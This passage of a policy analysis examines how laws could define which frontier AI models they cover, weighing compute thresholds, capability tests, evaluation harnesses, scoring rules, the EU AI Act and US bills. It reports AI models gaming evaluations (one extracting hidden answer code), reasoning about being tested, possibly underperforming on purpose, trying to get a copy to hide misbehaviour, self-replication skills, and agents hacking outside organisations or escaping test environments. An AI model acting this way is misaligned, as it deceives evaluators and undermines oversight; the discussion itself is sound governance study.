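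A start-up called AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The claim needs independent confirmation, and recognising a known flaw is easier than searching a large program for an unknown one. If the claim holds up, models far below any threshold for frontier AI already have part of the skill needed for an attack. Many more models could then help find a weakness than could turn it into a working attack, and a general threshold set to catch models that can build attacks would miss most of the models that can help find weaknesses.

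### Open models a few months behind

Critics of general-ability tests could point to open-weight models, which trail frontier models in cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for models released during most of 2025.

A lag in cyber ability is evidence against a link between general and dangerous ability only if it differs from the lag in general ability. For GLM-5.2, the two lags are similar. CAISI found its overall level close to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber level close to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI's overall score seems to include some cyber tests, which would make the two figures closer than they would otherwise be. Still, a regulator who knew only GLM-5.2's general level would have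 estimated its cyber level to within a few months.

The gap also depends on the kind of cyber test. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated company network. DeepSeek V4-Pro matches Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but on the network it falls below Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best cyber models even when it was released. AISI cannot tell whether the open models get stuck because they lack a particular hacking skill or because they lose track of what they are doing in long tasks. The second would be a weakness in general ability that a test of short questions would not detect.

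AISI tested only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. In biology, the gap could be larger or smaller.

Neither a general score nor a cyber score reflects price. AISI estimates that a full attempt at the simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, and only one of them has to succeed. Extra attempts don't help if the model can never complete a necessary step, but they could make a mediocre model much more dangerous against weak targets.

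### Skills for autonomous replication

Autonomous replication is hard to test directly because a realistic test would mean letting a model run uncontained. *RepliBench* therefore divides the ability into four parts: obtaining resources such as money or computing power, obtaining the model's own parameters, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping that copy running. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 groups. The first tests covered five leading models and found no credible threat of replication, although the models succeeded at many components and were improving fast.

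Transformer reports that self-replication skills increased quickly in AISI's later tests, with the best models' success rate on the component tasks rising from under 5% to over 60% in controlled settings. General skill at working alone rose over a similar period. AISI found that success at software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%.

These two abilities are probably related. Renting a server, installing software and keeping it running are ordinary system administration tasks, and a model that is good at them can use the same skills to copy itself. However, both figures are averages for the best models over time, and they have the same weakness as the cyber trends. A stronger test would check whether, among models released at about the same time, those better at programming are also better at the replication tasks.

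A 60% success rate on component tasks is also far from replication. If a model succeeds at each of the four parts 60% of the time, and each attempt is independent, it would complete all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6^4). If it cannot do one part, it will never succeed, whatever its average. Repeated attempts improve its chances when failure isn't certain, since a model that fails to rent one server can try another company. The tests also measure what a model can do when told to, not whether it would try on its own.

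### How little the standard benchmarks ask about danger

General benchmarks contain very few questions about dangerous abilities, so any prediction from them depends on the link between general and dangerous ability. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how few in *Bench-2-CoP* by comparing 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with the list of abilities in the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk.

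| Ability in the Code of Practice | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Planning over a long period | 851 |
| Attacking computer systems | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Acting without human oversight | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Doing AI research by itself | 0 |

About one in 4,000 of the questions is about cyberattacks or weapons. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the questions and agreed well with human experts on a sample, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The cyberattack and weapons counts could therefore be wrong by a large proportion, but they would still be tiny.

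The choice of benchmarks exaggerates the gap somewhat. Prandi and colleagues left out programming tests such as HumanEval because they considered such tests to have little direct relevance to safety. About 90% of the questions they included come from two collections, one of exam questions and one that tests for social bias. PortBench closely follows the cyber results, so difficult programming tests may be the most useful general evidence a regulator has about cyber danger.

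They conclude that public benchmarks alone are not enough to show that a developer has assessed systemic risk. That is right, but a general score may still be useful for choosing which models to assess. A test can predict an ability it doesn't directly measure, as a programming test seems to do for hacking. For loss of control, nobody has established such a link well enough to rely on it.

### Which models each criterion would catch

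In these results, whether general ability predicts dangerous ability depends on the kind of model. The general score in the table covers any model within a year of the best, as does the definition Brundage and colleagues propose.

| Domain and kind of model | Threshold of 10^26 FLOP | General score within a year of the best | Test for the particular harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: leading chatbot | Probably catches it | Catches it | Depends on how much help counts |
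| Biology: DNA or protein model | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the test suits such models |
| Cyber: Mythos Preview | Probably catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Cyber: GLM-5.2 | Depends on its training compute | Catches it | Depends on where the line is |
| Cyber: small model that can spot flaws | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it only with a low line |
| Replication: leading agent | Probably catches it | Catches it | Catches it if the test covers all four parts |

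In biology and chemistry, a general ability score will identify the chatbots with the most hazardous knowledge. It will also include models that may give a beginner little practical help, but this is tolerable in a first filter. A knowledge test about pathogens would have much the same problem, which only laboratory trials with human participants can correct. A general score does not work at all for sequence models, so they need a separate rule, either a lower compute threshold or a test of what they can design.

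A general score that includes hard programming tasks is a good way to find models worth examining for cyberattack risk. It is too imprecise for deciding which safeguards a model needs, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are close on most of CAISI's tests but differ by 16 points at building working attacks. A direct cyber test can measure that difference. But a regulator that sets its threshold at Mythos Preview's level will leave out GLM-5.2, whose users can remove its safeguards.

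For autonomous replication, the general and specific criteria would probably identify the same few models today, because only the strongest agents do well at the component tasks. That could change if a developer trained a smaller model specifically to manage servers. Such a model might do well at the replication tasks despite an unremarkable general score, and a regulator would find out only by testing it on those tasks.

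## Whether a capability test can serve as a legal trigger

A capability test can pick out the right models and still make a poor legal rule. Developers need to know when their duties start, and a court may have to decide whether a model was above the threshold. Both are fairly easy with a compute figure but harder with capability tests, whether for breadth or for a particular danger, because the results arrive late and depend on who runs the test and how.

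### Duties that start before the result

Test results come too late for duties that should apply during training, but how much this matters depends on the danger. The Frontier Model Forum's report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only after wide release, so developers can address it shortly before then. But a model that can act by itself, deceive its testers or help a sophisticated attacker who steals it could be dangerous during training.

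For those dangers, the law would need a forecast. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), OpenAI made one for GPT-4, predicting its average result on HumanEval programming problems from runs that used up to 1,000 times less compute, although results on individual problems did not always improve with scale. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that such forecasts were useful when the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of the larger one's compute. If the same ratio held for a run of 10^26 FLOP, a developer would need results from models of about 10^24 FLOP, which cost roughly $700,000 each by Heim and Koessler's estimates. However, the largest model tested in *Pretraining Scaling Laws* used only 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

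Other tasks are much harder to forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. As models got better at predicting text, their performance on the other 28 got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Details such as the number of answer choices could change the pattern. Sudden jumps are the most important changes to anticipate in a safety law, but results from smaller models give little warning of them.

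In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how well a model could do given its pre-training compute and good further training, a question that suits a law better. Using thousands of open-weight models, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at each amount of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, that score is 42% on the GPQA science questions and 54% on MATH-level-5. On four of six benchmarks, estimates based on one period's models also worked for the next period's, but in mathematics newer models kept exceeding the estimates. Most periods were only three months long, and a legal forecast might have to hold for a year or more.

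All these forecasts concern ordinary benchmarks, so using them to predict weapons or hacking ability also depends on the uncertain link between general and dangerous ability. They seem good enough to trigger precautions such as better security during training, but not a ban on the training run. The performance criterion in the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 already relied on a forecast of this kind.

Developers can also test a partly trained model. The Frontier Model Forum describes running quick benchmarks during training to look for unusual jumps, which can lead to closer testing and tighter security. But nobody can yet reliably infer real-world ability from a benchmark gain, and a model may do badly early on simply because its developer hasn't fine-tuned it yet. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice similarly treats evaluation as part of a model's whole life,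 and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes lighter checks at chosen points during development, then a full assessment before release. These checks are duties for developers already covered by the rules, so they don't show that the same tests could decide whom the rules cover.

A lower threshold would help with timing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government-run project report capabilities well before they reach a level that would justify a pause. Suppose regulators consider a model dangerous once it completes 60% of a set of cyberattacks. If early duties start at 30%, a developer whose half-trained model reaches 35% still has time to improve security. This works only if the model gains less than 30 percentage points between tests.

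### The same model with different tools

To test a model on a game or a long task, an evaluator needs a harness, a program that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. Changing the harness can change a model's score by far more than the difference between two leading models' scores.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that scores models on how efficiently they play compared with people. The non-profit behind it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores at different levels of reasoning effort:

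| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, as OpenAI's own products do. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so the higher score did not come from spending more on computing.

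A law with an 80% threshold would cover GPT-6 Astra on one harness and exempt it on the other. OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving reasoning and condensing histories raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI wanted the higher score because it made the model look better, but a developer trying to stay below a legal threshold would prefer the standard harness and could defend the choice as neutral.

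A regulator could also accidentally confuse the harness's contribution with the model's. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many people, including TNW in its own coverage, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. A rule based on a reference model would make the same mistake if it compared a developer's latest result with an old published score.

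ARC Prize now reports both results because a common harness is better for comparing models, while the provider's own features show more of what a model can do in use. A law could make the same distinction. Hobbhahn and colleagues would give every agent the same basic tools for a ranking, such as a command line, Python and a code editor, because the regulator needs only relative differences. A test for a dangerous ability should use better tools, because an attacker will use them too.

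Even a well-equipped developer cannot try everything that users will later build. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three ways in which a model's abilities can grow without a better base model:

- Inference gains come from using more computation to answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
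- Systems gains come from tools, scaffolds and narrow fine-tuning. Google's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw.
- Asset gains come from things the developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised military hardware.

One proposal is for testers to measure what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than look for the model's absolute limit. A law could apply, for example, if a group with $50,000, three months and publicly available tools could use the model to break into a well-defended network. This test is much clearer than asking what the model is "capable of", though its result may change when somebody publishes a better scaffold.

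A test result therefore needs a date, and some event has to prompt a new test. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers watch public leaderboards and retest models when new techniques appear. They would also give some responsibility to companies whose systems are much more capable than the models they are built on. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from sharing the responsibility, but the ARC-AGI-3 results support their main point. They acknowledge that the base model still limits what tools can add and that the most impressive demonstrations have used leading models. This is a good reason to keep testing models, but not to treat one test before release as final.

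Forecasting could in principle cover later improvements too. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is most promising for inference gains, where researchers have begun to find regular trends, and least promising for restricted assets, whose present effects are hard to estimate. They do not think safety decisions can rest on such forecasts yet.

### Three results for one model

Even with a fixed harness, a test result can depend on how the answers are scored. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

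| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a result of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. If a law used Mythos as its reference model, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual rule, but it would probably qualify easily if cheating counted as success.

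A regulator could choose the scoring rule in advance, but the right choice depends on the purpose of the test. A model that steals the answer to a 50-hour programming task has not shown that it can do 50 hours of programming, so a test of general ability should count the attempt as a failure. In a cyber test, however, breaking into wherever the answers are stored may be the very skill the law is meant to address.

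The measurement would also remain uncertain. If the threshold were 24 hours, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol under its usual rule would fall below it, but the uncertainty interval extends well above it. METR considers none of its three estimates a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its best competitors on software and research tasks.

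A legal test needs a similar fallback for inconclusive results. If the interval includes the threshold, the law could let the regulator cover the model provisionally while it considers other evidence. Provisional coverage would be reasonable if it meant reporting or further testing, but harsh if it kept the model off the market for months. GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case, since METR detected a higher rate of cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested on this harness. But a rule for frontier AI has to work for the newest models, which are the most likely to behave in ways the testers did not expect.

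### Low scores on purpose

When a high score on a capability test brings legal duties, a developer has a reason to want a low score. Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss how a developer could get one, either by training the model to do badly on the relevant tests or by testing a capable model badly.

Their main defence against bad training is to forbid developers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. They expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to reveal violations, and the regulator could add hidden questions. They would counter bad testing with exact instructions for each benchmark. If the regulator gets a much better result using the methods the developer claims to have used, the regulator's result takes precedence. They also expect a developer to worry that a low score will put off customers.

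These measures would work better for general benchmarks than for tests of dangerous abilities. Customers may choose a model for its programming score, but hardly anybody chooses one for its ability to help novices make pathogens, and a low score on that ability is good publicity. Hobbhahn and colleagues also acknowledge that developers could more easily understate a model's abilities in agent tests, which leave more choices about tools and prompts.

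Repeating the developer's method can expose a false report, but it also can't show that the method was poor. If a developer used and disclosed a token limit as tight as the one that spoiled DeepSeek-R1's result, a regulator repeating the test would get the same low score. The regulator should be free to use better methods, so long as it explains them and lets the developer reply.

A model might also recognise a test and deliberately underperform without its developer's help. METR saw substantial evidence of GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. These findings make it harder to assume that a low score reflects what a model can do. However, neither shows that the model hid an ability, and its cheating in METR's tests tended to raise its scores.

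METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI noticed and reported such behaviour. It says it might worry more about a later model that showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Checking whether it had would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers do not normally get before a release.

One partial safeguard is to treat a surprisingly low score as a reason for more tests, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests. Compute can help identify which scores are surprisingly low. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP scores no better than models trained with 10^23, something went wrong in either the training or the test. Zhang and colleagues' estimates of the best score attainable at each level of compute could provide the comparison. Many honest developers fall well short of that score, so a gap would justify more testing but wouldn't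 be enough evidence of dishonesty.

### Certainty and the power to change the test

In *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) advise California on its frontier AI report. They ask how confidently a company can predict whether a rule will cover it, and how quickly the regulator can resolve doubts. Compute does well on both, so they recommend it as the first filter, with capability tests as a complement.

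A capability test can still give fair notice, meaning that people can find out what the law requires before the state punishes them for breaking it. The law would have to publish the abilities it covers, the permitted tools and the scoring rule. Its duties would have to start only after the developer has received the result and had some time to act on it. The test questions could stay secret, as in De Mooy's proposal for the June 2026 order.

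The law also has to let someone change the test. Hobbhahn and colleagues want a review every six months, but *Legal Considerations* estimates that an ordinary US federal rule takes from several months to several years. The agency has to publish a proposal, answer public comments and usually wait another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months. At that pace, a new benchmark could be saturated by the time a rule adopting it took effect.

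Congress can shorten these steps or set deadlines. Agencies can also skip some of them for good cause, as the Department of Commerce did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule on exporting AI chips to China. The regulation could also set the method for choosing tests and let the agency update the list. A company might then argue that changing the tests changes the rule, so Congress should authorise such updates explicitly.

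Explicit authority also matters because of the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022. Under it, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of a law that lets an agency set the "technical conditions" for frontier models. The agency uses compute for ten years, then adds a capability test because developers have found a cheap way to train powerful models. A court might decide that Congress never clearly authorised the new test. A statute that starts with compute should therefore mention capability tests from the beginning.

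Very broad permission also has risks, because the nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This standard is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935, but the standard may become stricter. Arnold and Bernardo propose a purpose clause that limits future updates, for instance to the most advanced models in at least one domain or to models that substantially increase a stated risk. They also want regular reviews, enough expert staff, and notice and comment before changes.

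Developers also need a way to challenge a result. A court is poorly placed to decide how capable a model is, but it can check whether the regulator followed its published procedure and, if not, order a new test. It makes sense to keep security duties in force during an appeal, because nobody can take back a stolen model. Arnold and Bernardo also describe exemptions for models that prove harmless after months of use or that people have stopped using. The law would have to specify who grants an exemption, what evidence the developer must provide and whether the exemption expires.

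### Who runs the test

Self-assessment is the quickest option because the developer already has the model, the tools and the staff. Developers sometimes place their own models above a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. But OpenAI wrote those thresholds and can change them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) found that only xAI's framework specified which tests the company would use, and even xAI had not decided which scores would trigger a response.

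The Frontier Model Forum reports that most leading developers separate the people who test a model from those who build it, and that some write down their methods before testing. Both practices make it harder to adjust a test after seeing the result, though the testers and builders still work for the same company. EU law also relies on developers to evaluate their most advanced models. According to the research centre CSET, developers that follow the Code of Practice get more legal certainty because regulators presume they comply.

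A government agency has no commercial interest in the score. It may have restricted assets that a developer lacks, such as information about undisclosed software flaws, which would let it test for some of the gains that Goemans and colleagues describe. An agency could complete some tests within the 30 days of access that the June 2026 order allows. The Frontier Model Forum says that benchmark comparisons take days, and that tests of particular dangerous skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks. A laboratory trial with novices, like the eight-week one by Hong and colleagues, would not fit, and the Forum doubts that such trials are feasible for every model.

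Third-party testers can supply some of the expertise a government would otherwise have to hire, but the developer may control what they publish. METR had good access for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI provided the finished model, a version without its usual guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the staff would check only for confidential information, and that their review did not change its conclusions. Still, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

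If legal duties depended on such a test, the law would have to give the tester a right of access and a right to report to the regulator without the developer's approval. Developers could run the standard tests themselves, and the agency or an approved auditor could repeat them only for models near the threshold and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because a developer that deliberately keeps a score low will probably report one well below the threshold.

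## Combining compute, breadth and harm in one definition

Counting compute takes little effort but misses some dangerous models. Capability tests can catch more of them, but running the tests on every model would be too much work. Most definitions in use therefore combine criteria, and how many models they cover depends heavily on whether a model must meet all the criteria or only one.

### "And", "or" and one test after another

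Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous. A compute threshold flags 8 of the dangerous models and 38 of the harmless ones. A test for dangerous abilities flags 9 of the dangerous models and 19 of the harmless ones. If the two tests make unrelated mistakes, the averages are as follows.

| Models the law covers | Dangerous (of 10) | Harmless (of 190) | Danger tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those above the compute threshold | 8 | 38 | 0 |
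| Those that the danger test flags | 9 | 19 | 200 |
| Those that meet both conditions | 7.2 | 3.8 | 46 |
| Those that meet either condition | 9.8 | 53.2 | 154 |

The "and" rule excludes almost all the harmless models but misses nearly three in ten of the dangerous ones. The "or" rule misses hardly any dangerous models but covers 53 harmless ones. It also requires a danger test for every model below the compute threshold, so the regulator would have to find all of them, including many small and obscure ones.

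A sequence applies the compute threshold first and runs the more expensive danger test only on the models above it. If duties apply only to models that meet both conditions, this is an "and" rule that misses the same models but needs 154 fewer danger tests. A law can also attach duties to each step, so that all 46 models above the compute threshold need testing and reports, but only the 11 or so that the danger test flags need expensive safeguards.

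In practice, the mistakes are often related. A compute threshold and a danger test written for chatbots will both miss a model of DNA sequences, so a definition that joins them with "or" still misses it. Combining the compute threshold with a test of what the model can do with DNA would work much better.

Lawmakers have tried both requiring models to meet every criterion and requiring them to meet only one. Biden's 2023 order covered only models that met its criteria for breadth, size and danger, which excluded small biology models. The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered models that met either a compute or an expected-performance criterion, while the final version required them to meet both compute and cost criteria.

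### The EU's combination

To be classified as a model with systemic risk under the EU AI Act, a model must first be general-purpose, which is the Act's breadth test. Under Article 51, it must then either have "high impact capabilities" or have capabilities or impact that the European Commission decides are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

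Compute is only evidence of capability in this design. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out what happens next:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Because developers plan their compute in advance, this can happen before training ends.
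2. The provider may argue in its notification that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the category.
4. The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.
5. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

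*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that the provider's argument must concern what the model can do. Meta could make a decent case for Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the threshold but now far behind the best models. The rules are less clear about a model that was among the best when its provider notified the Commission and has since fallen behind. The European Commission expects the list of covered models to change as the state of the art advances, but Article 52 provides for reassessment only of models that the Commission designated.

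Read literally, Article 51 can cover a strong model that doesn't exceed 10^25 FLOP. If a developer matched the best models with 10^24 FLOP, its model would have high-impact capabilities, and the developer would have to notify the Commission. But the article refers only to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" and names no benchmark or score. Hobbhahn and colleagues designed their formula to fill this gap. Until the Commission adopts something similar, compute is the only part of the test that a provider can check with much confidence.

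### What the Commission can consider

When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* page and another copy of the annex between them list these:

- The number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute.
- The kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example.
- Results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the number of tasks the model can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy, its scalability and its access to tools.
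- Its reach, meaning its impact on the EU market through the number of people and businesses that use it.

The annex doesn't weight its criteria or set a passing score, and Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment. One criterion may sometimes be decisive. The European Commission mentions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be, which would help with a modest model that becomes powerful inside an agent.

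Reach is a different kind of criterion from compute, breadth and dangerous ability. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once its provider makes it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A mediocre model could meet this threshold, and a flaw in it could spread to thousands of products. However, counting registered users works badly for open-weight models, which people can download and run without registering.

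Annex XIII hardly addresses severe harm. No criterion mentions weapons or cyberattacks, and the reference to biological sequences has limited effect because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, which excludes a model that handles only DNA. The reference could matter for a chatbot that also reads and writes DNA sequences.

Once a model is in the category, its provider must address several kinds of large-scale harm, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These include biological or nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and violations of fundamental rights.

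It is hard to judge how well this design works, because no designation, successful rebuttal or change to the 10^25 threshold appears to have become public by late 2026. The Commission can amend the threshold itself, and its scientific panel of 60 independent experts is in place, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

The first big enforcement case under the EU's AI Act raises the question of whether the Act covers unreleased models, which no choice of threshold would settle. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If the Act's exemption for unreleased research models applies, a model could cause damage from inside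 a laboratory without being covered, however capable it is.

### Covering companies instead of models

A law that covers the company would avoid this problem, because its duties could apply to everything the company does, including internal testing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes a law of this kind. It might apply, for example, to any company that spends more than a set amount per year on AI research or computing. American law already regulates companies this way in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly.

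The first argument is that compute thresholds miss strong small models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1 with a much smaller version, o1-mini, that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. The later o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in those subjects. Neither small model is likely to have reached 10^26 FLOP, but a law that covered OpenAI as a company would have covered both.

They also expect compute to become harder to count. Industry observers estimate that training after the initial run accounted for 10 to 20% of a model's compute by mid-2025, up from about 1%. If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, a law has to specify whether the repeated part counts twice. A harder case arises when a covered model helps invent a more efficient design, which the company then uses to train a second model below the threshold. Lawmakers could answer such questions,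 but the answers might differ between states.

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a law could use dangerous abilities as its trigger instead. They see frontier AI regulation largely as a way to find out which model properties are dangerous, and a law cannot do that if it applies only after somebody has identified those properties. Much of the danger may also come from something other than a model's properties, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a rival stealing a secret algorithm.

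Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies making them. New dangers will therefore probably appear first at a large company, where the law would help the government learn about them. However, the government could have little warning before a small developer releases a dangerous model. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber skills by only four to seven months, and a start-up can fine-tune an open-weight model cheaply. For specialised biology models, there might be no warning at all, since no large company has to build one first.

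A spending trigger can also cover too much, since a company that spends billions on self-driving cars might qualify without training a general-purpose model. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want company size to be the only basis for regulating AI, and their proposal excludes narrow systems. Their argument is strongest for deciding who must disclose information and manage risks across a whole company, and much weaker for finding every dangerous model.

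### Two bills in Congress

The two main federal proposals combine breadth, compute and company size. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. They then split it into 11 bills and put its safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. According to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November.

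The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) and *FRONTIER Act* (2026) both define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, but neither definition includes a way to measure any of these. The texts differ mainly in how they sort developers into the company tiers shown in the table.

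| Tier | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million in the previous year | No minimum revenue |
| Large | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| Very large | No such tier | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
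| Who needs a licensed outside body to assess its safety measures | Large developers | Very large developers |

Suppose a laboratory has trained a frontier model and spent $2 billion on AI over three years, but earned only $20 million a year. The draft doesn't count it as a frontier developer, but the FRONTIER Act counts it as a large one, which must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Suppose instead that an established software company has trained a frontier model, earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI over three years. The draft treats it as a large developer, while the FRONTIER Act puts it in the lowest tier. The FRONTIER Act's approach seems better, because spending on AI is a stronger sign of what a company can build than sales are.

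The FRONTIER Act's tiers depend on compute and money, although Saxena describes the bill as setting obligations according to what a system can do. Capability matters later, when a large developer must set its own risk thresholds and check whether each frontier model has an ability that could cause a catastrophe. This duty covers only the company's frontier models, so a small model like o3-mini could fall outside it even though its developer is in the highest tier. The bill therefore uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of sorting companies by size without gaining that idea's main advantage.

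The bill also grants a power that depends directly on how dangerous a model is. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless renewed. But this power also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a DNA model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations turned out to be extremely dangerous, the Secretary would need some other law to stop it.

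### Who can change the definition

Any combination of criteria will need updating. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to make sure that somebody can replace the metric itself, as well as update the threshold values. If compute stops predicting what models can do, adjusting the compute threshold won't help much.

The FRONTIER Act falls short of this advice. It would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them or replace them with a capability test. The official would therefore have no power to include strong new models that fall below the compute threshold. Reviews would take place at least every two years, and the official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main reason to lower a compute threshold.

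States might not be able to fill the gap either. The bill would stop them from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. Its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

California's SB 53 allows more kinds of change, but each is slower because the legislature must approve what the state's technology department recommends in its annual review. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, Scott Singer and colleagues list which companies the law should cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They see the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and they want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. This would help the state judge whether its compute threshold still covers the right ones.

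The EU gives its regulator the most freedom. The Commission can change both the compute threshold and the Annex XIII criteria without a new act of Parliament.

### Five definitions applied to five models

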